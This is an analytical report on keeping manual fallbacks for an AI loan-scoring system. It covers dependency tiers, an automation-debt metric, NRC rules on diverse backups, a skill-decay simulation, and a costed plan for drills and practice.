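The dependency map sorted each AI dependency by whether the firm could replace it, fall back to a reduced service, or do neither. Shelby combines these classes with criticality, meaning how much a dependency's failure would damage an important service.

| Tier | Dependency | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical and irreducible | Plan for exit, tell the board, seek assurance from the provider, and work to make it replaceable |
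| 2 | Critical, but degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the AI, and rehearse the fallback |
| 3 | Less critical and irreducible | Contain and monitor it, in case a critical service starts to use it |
| 4 | Less critical and substitutable | Ordinary monitoring and change control |

The first two tiers differ in whether the fallback works. Shelby writes that a fallback "that is documented but not resourced is not a control", so a manual process that is only documented can't keep a dependency out of Tier 1.

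By this standard, the loan desk's scorer is in Tier 1, and the bank should record it there until the desk passes a drill. It would be in Tier 2 if the desk could fall back to manual work within its tolerance, but in the drill the reviewers fell eight urgent applications short.

Tier 1 treatment also lets the bank choose a remedy. It can improve the manual process, keep the fixed rules or prepare a second model, and any of these moves the scorer to Tier 2 if it works in a test.

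The matrix is coarse because criticality has only two levels and, as Shelby acknowledges, both axes are qualitative. He suggests that a later version could score the time and effort needed to replace each component. A dependency's tier also doesn't show whether anyone would notice wrong answers, so a Tier 2 dependency still needs a separate limit on errors.

### The Santander protocol's outcomes

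The protocol that contains the RR score checks savings, loss of know-how, resilience, regulation and public trust, in that order. The first failed check determines the outcome.

| Outcome | What leads to it | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| Automate | The role passes every check | Goes ahead, and re-evaluates every quarter |
| Preserve | Savings under 15%, or too much loss of know-how or resilience | Keeps the human role, records why, and reviews yearly |
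| Augment | Too much loss of public trust | Has AI assist while a person decides, and gradually records what people know |
| Hybrid | Too much regulatory exposure, or several moderate risks | Has AI do the work while a person supervises, and splits the role |

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues average the four risk scores to find roles with several moderate risks, weighting know-how and regulation at 0.30 each, resilience at 0.25 and trust at 0.15. A role that passes every separate check still becomes hybrid if this average is 0.60 or more.

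The recommendation for a role that fails on resilience is always to keep it human. That suits a small team that handles rare emergencies, but it can be wrong for high-volume work, where a second automated system might protect the service better.

The loan role passes the resilience check with 0.61, but its regulatory exposure in the UK is 0.85, so the protocol makes it hybrid. This matches what the desk already does, but the reason is legal. The role in the example has no manual backup, and the protocol still allows AI to do the work.

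### Automation debt and its exemption

An organisation can automate a process one harmless step at a time until nobody can run the whole. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues call this automation debt, by analogy with the technical debt that programmers build up through shortcuts. They measure it as:

time spent on fully automated steps ÷ time spent on all steps

A result of 0.80 or more triggers a warning. The result is calculated for each part of a process as well as for the whole, so one fully automated department can trigger a warning by itself.

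Their example is a lending process with five steps of equal length: scanning documents, checking identity, fetching credit records, scoring the application and making the offer. If all five are automated, the debt is 1.00 and the warning appears. If the law requires a person to review the scoring, that step becomes hybrid and the debt falls to 0.80. This still reaches the threshold, but no warning appears because the protocol exempts any process with a legally required human reviewer at any step.

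The exemption assumes that such a reviewer gives the organisation a way to recover. But a legal duty to review decisions doesn't mean she could make them without the software, or make enough of them. Two banks could have the same software and equally capable reviewers, while only one bank has the legal duty. An outage would harm both equally, but only the bank without the duty would get a warning, even if both processes were 99% automated.

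The exemption has some merit, because a manager who wants to cut costs can't easily remove a reviewer the law requires, and training an existing reviewer is quicker than hiring one in an emergency. However, Rodríguez Arias and colleagues themselves cite warnings in earlier research that formal human oversight doesn't guarantee real control. A better rule would lift the warning only if people had run the step without the software in the past year, at the volume an outage would require.

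Another problem is that the formula counts hybrid steps as not automated, even though the AI does the work and people only supervise. If all five lending steps were hybrid, the debt would be zero.

The assessor can instead measure the share of necessary work that people could not do. At the pace of the drill, the loan desk's reviewers would leave 336 of 400 applications undecided each day, or 84%. They would miss 8 of the 60 urgent applications on the first day, or 13%. The figure for urgent applications is more useful because the bank never intended to decide everything by hand.

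### What US nuclear regulation requires of a backup

Nuclear regulation has stricter tests for a backup, and some of them apply well to offices. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) is guidance for staff who review nuclear plants' digital safety systems for common-cause failures from hidden design faults. The agency holds that traditional methods can't predict how likely these failures are, so its reviewers ask what would happen if one occurred.

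In 1993 the NRC decided that if a common-cause failure could disable a safety function, the plant had to have a diverse backup, meaning one unlikely to fail from the same cause. The backup could perform the same function or a different one that would serve the same purpose. In May 2023 the NRC approved a more flexible policy. A company must now provide a diverse backup unless it shows that the failure would add little to the plant's risk, or that other measures adequately prevent the failure or limit its effects.

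The control room must also have displays and manual controls, independent of the digital system, for the most important safety functions, such as cooling the reactor core. A company may propose another approach if the plant would be equally safe.

Under the NRC guidance, two systems must differ in more than their programs to count as diverse. They also cannot share power supplies, memory or communication modules whose failure could disable both, or even maintenance tools. A company does not need diversity if it tests every possible combination and sequence of inputs. That may be feasible for a simple device, but no bank could do it for a model that reads free text.

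Manual action can count as the diverse backup if it meets these conditions:

- A human-factors evaluation has shown that operators can take the action reliably.
- The equipment they use is unlikely to fail from the same cause as the digital system.
- They can reach that equipment during the emergency, and it will work in those conditions.
- Their displays and controls are good enough to keep the plant within its operating limits.

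Operators must also be able to act in time to limit the harm. The company has to show that operators have enough time for each event, but the conditions set no fixed number of minutes. The guidance refers to the human-factors chapter of the agency's review plan for a way to evaluate the action.

An assessor can make a similar comparison at the loan desk. The time available runs from when the software stops to the applicant's deadline. The time needed includes noticing the outage, getting authority, opening the file and deciding. In the drill, the first decision took 90 minutes, which would be too late for an applicant with a deadline in an hour. If the shift leader could authorise manual decisions, the first would take about 40 minutes, leaving 20 minutes before that deadline.

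The guidance also recommends connecting manual controls beyond the point where the digital system could fail. For the loan desk, this means a reviewer's approval should go straight to the system that issues loans. If it has to pass through the scorer, reviewers can decide applications during an outage but can't complete any loans.

The NRC warns that a partial failure that falsely indicates success can take operators longer to sort out than a complete failure. Silent degradation has the same effect in an office, so the time needed should include the time it takes to notice the problem.

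These rules may change again. In March 2026 the NRC released drafts of *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*.

### How much practice people need

A manual fallback that passes once will get worse unless people practise. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a simulation to estimate how much practice preserves ability. Their main equation is:

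change in ability = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is a person's ability, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of work she leaves to AI. The first term is learning, at rate α. She learns only from the work she does herself, and she learns slowly if she has little ability left. The small constant ε lets her relearn some ability even after losing all of it. The second term is forgetting, at rate β. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate.

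The researchers simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with AI capability set at 0.9 out of 1, and varied the share of time the AI was unavailable.

| Time without AI | Average ability at the end |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.127 |
| 5% | 0.16 |
| 12% | 0.208 |
| 20% | 0.278 |
| 25% | 0.346 |

In the simulation, people who spent 25% of their time without AI ended up with 2.7 times the ability of people who always had it, which the researchers describe as antifragility. But that was still only about a third of full ability, well below the paper's resilience threshold of 0.5. The benefit ranged from 1.2-fold to 11-fold, depending on the simulation's settings.

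The field evidence behind the model is thin. For each of four fields, Park and colleagues chose a forgetting rate to match one measured decline, which is always possible when the rate is adjustable. For pilots, they treated the 38% who failed certain awareness tasks as a 38% loss of ability, although the pilot study had no earlier scores for the same people. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as the measure of delegation, but they concede this can't establish what caused the decline in scores. They say current evidence supports the forgetting rates but not the model's prediction of a sudden collapse.

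The field studies also measured losses over very different periods. Students scored 17% lower on unaided exams after four 90-minute sessions with GPT-4. The Polish endoscopists' detection rate fell within three months, though perhaps for other reasons. The pilots had used automation for much of their careers. None of these studies compared weekly practice with monthly or yearly practice, so a bank can't use them to determine which interval is best.

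The simulation can't show how people should space their practice either, because it varies the share of time without AI and not the spacing. Aviation sets intervals by rule, and US airline pilots, for example, must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. That rule is a reasonable precedent for practising at least every quarter, but it doesn't prove that 90 days is right for pilots, let alone for loan reviewers.

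The kind of help matters as well as the amount. In the student experiment, a version of the AI that gave hints instead of answers eliminated the decline. A reviewer who reads the payslip before the summary may likewise keep more of her skill than one who reads the summary first.

Park and colleagues suggest one AI-free day a week and estimate that it would reduce productivity by about 20% that day. At the loan desk the reduction would be 84%, and clearing the backlog would take more than three of the four remaining working days. The desk's reviewers should therefore take turns practising manual review while the software keeps running.

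### A year at the loan desk

The assessor starts with the cheapest fix, which is to give the shift leader authority to approve manual work. This alone raises first-day capacity from 52 applications to 58, two short of the 60 that are urgent.

The bank should next try six months of practice and see whether it helps before hiring anyone. If practice restored the team's speed from before the software, 11 applications an hour, eight reviewers could decide about 80 applications on the first day, and six could just manage the urgent ones. If it didn't, the desk would need nine reviewers on duty every day, one more than it has.

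Each reviewer spends half a day a week deciding routine applications from the documents alone. The reviewers take different half-days, and newer staff sometimes work beside colleagues who did the job before the software was introduced. This takes 10% of the team's time, so the desk can still handle 90 escalated cases a day. It normally gets 80. On about one day in ten, more than 90 will arrive, and the shift leader should postpone that day's practice.

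The team should practice on a random sample of applications that the scorer has just decided, without seeing its decisions. The team will decide about 1,600 a year, which also gives the assessor a continuous check on the scorer's errors. If a reviewer and the scorer disagree, a second reviewer settles the case before the bank replies to the applicant.

To decide how often to run drills, the assessor asks how long the fallback could be broken without anyone knowing. Suppose some change, such as a new login system, breaks it once a year on average, and each drill finds the problem so that the bank can fix it at once. If T is the time between drills in years, the share of time the fallback is broken is:

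1 − (1 − e^(−T)) ÷ T

| Drills | Share of time the fallback is broken | Applications the drills delay each year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 37% | 180 |
| Every six months | 21% | 360 |
| Quarterly | 12% | 720 |
| Monthly | 4% | 2,160 |

Quarterly drills are a reasonable compromise. They may delay more applications than the 510 or so that the bank expects real outages to delay each year, but the waits last hours, well within the 24-hour tolerance. Once a month, one reviewer should also spend 15 minutes checking that she can open a file and record an approval without the scorer. This check delays nobody and finds many of the same faults sooner.

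The four drills should test different failures, on dates the reviewers don't know:

1. Provider X goes down on an ordinary day.
2. The scorer keeps running but shows wrong decisions.
3. Provider X goes down when only six reviewers are at work.
4. The staff login fails, and the reviewers have to use a separate route to the files.

The table below gives the cost in reviewers' time, at about £31 an hour.

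| Activity | Hours a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly unaided work | 1,600 | £50,000 |
| Monthly access checks | 3 | £100 |
| Quarterly drills, including rechecking the decisions | 208 | £6,500 |
| Yearly tests with planted errors and harder files | 195 | £6,100 |
| Total | About 2,000 | £62,700 |

The total is about the cost of one reviewer, but the desk doesn't have to hire one because its reviewers already have about 3,200 spare hours a year.

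The managers can compare this cost with the harm it prevents. A three-day outage puts 180 urgent applicants at risk. If the fallback would protect all of them with this plan and none without it, the bank spends about £700 per applicant protected when such an outage happens every two years, and about £3,500 when it happens every ten. Spending £3,500 could still be worthwhile if the applicant would otherwise lose a house, but probably not if she would only have to buy a car a week later.

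Someone will be tempted to cut the team because reviewers have spare hours. If the vendor halved the escalation rate, four reviewers could handle the 40 cases a day, but an outage would still require at least six. If practice has restored the reviewers' old speed, the bank should set the minimum at six. It should then subtract the £125,000 a year that the two extra reviewers cost from the savings it claims from automation.

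The yearly review is too late for some changes. The assessor should repeat the relevant tests sooner if:

- a supplier changes its model, its computers or its owner
- the monthly escalation rate moves by more than five percentage points
- the share of freelancers, or of any other difficult group, rises by half
- an experienced reviewer leaves, or fewer than the minimum number are on duty
- another automated system starts to depend on the desk's decisions
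- a real outage or a new kind of fraud causes harm that the tests did not predict.

If the desk fails a drill, the bank should fix the cause and repeat the drill within a month. If it fails again, the managers should stop counting the reviewers as a fallback, tell the board that the scorer is a Tier 1 dependency, and pay for the automated backup.
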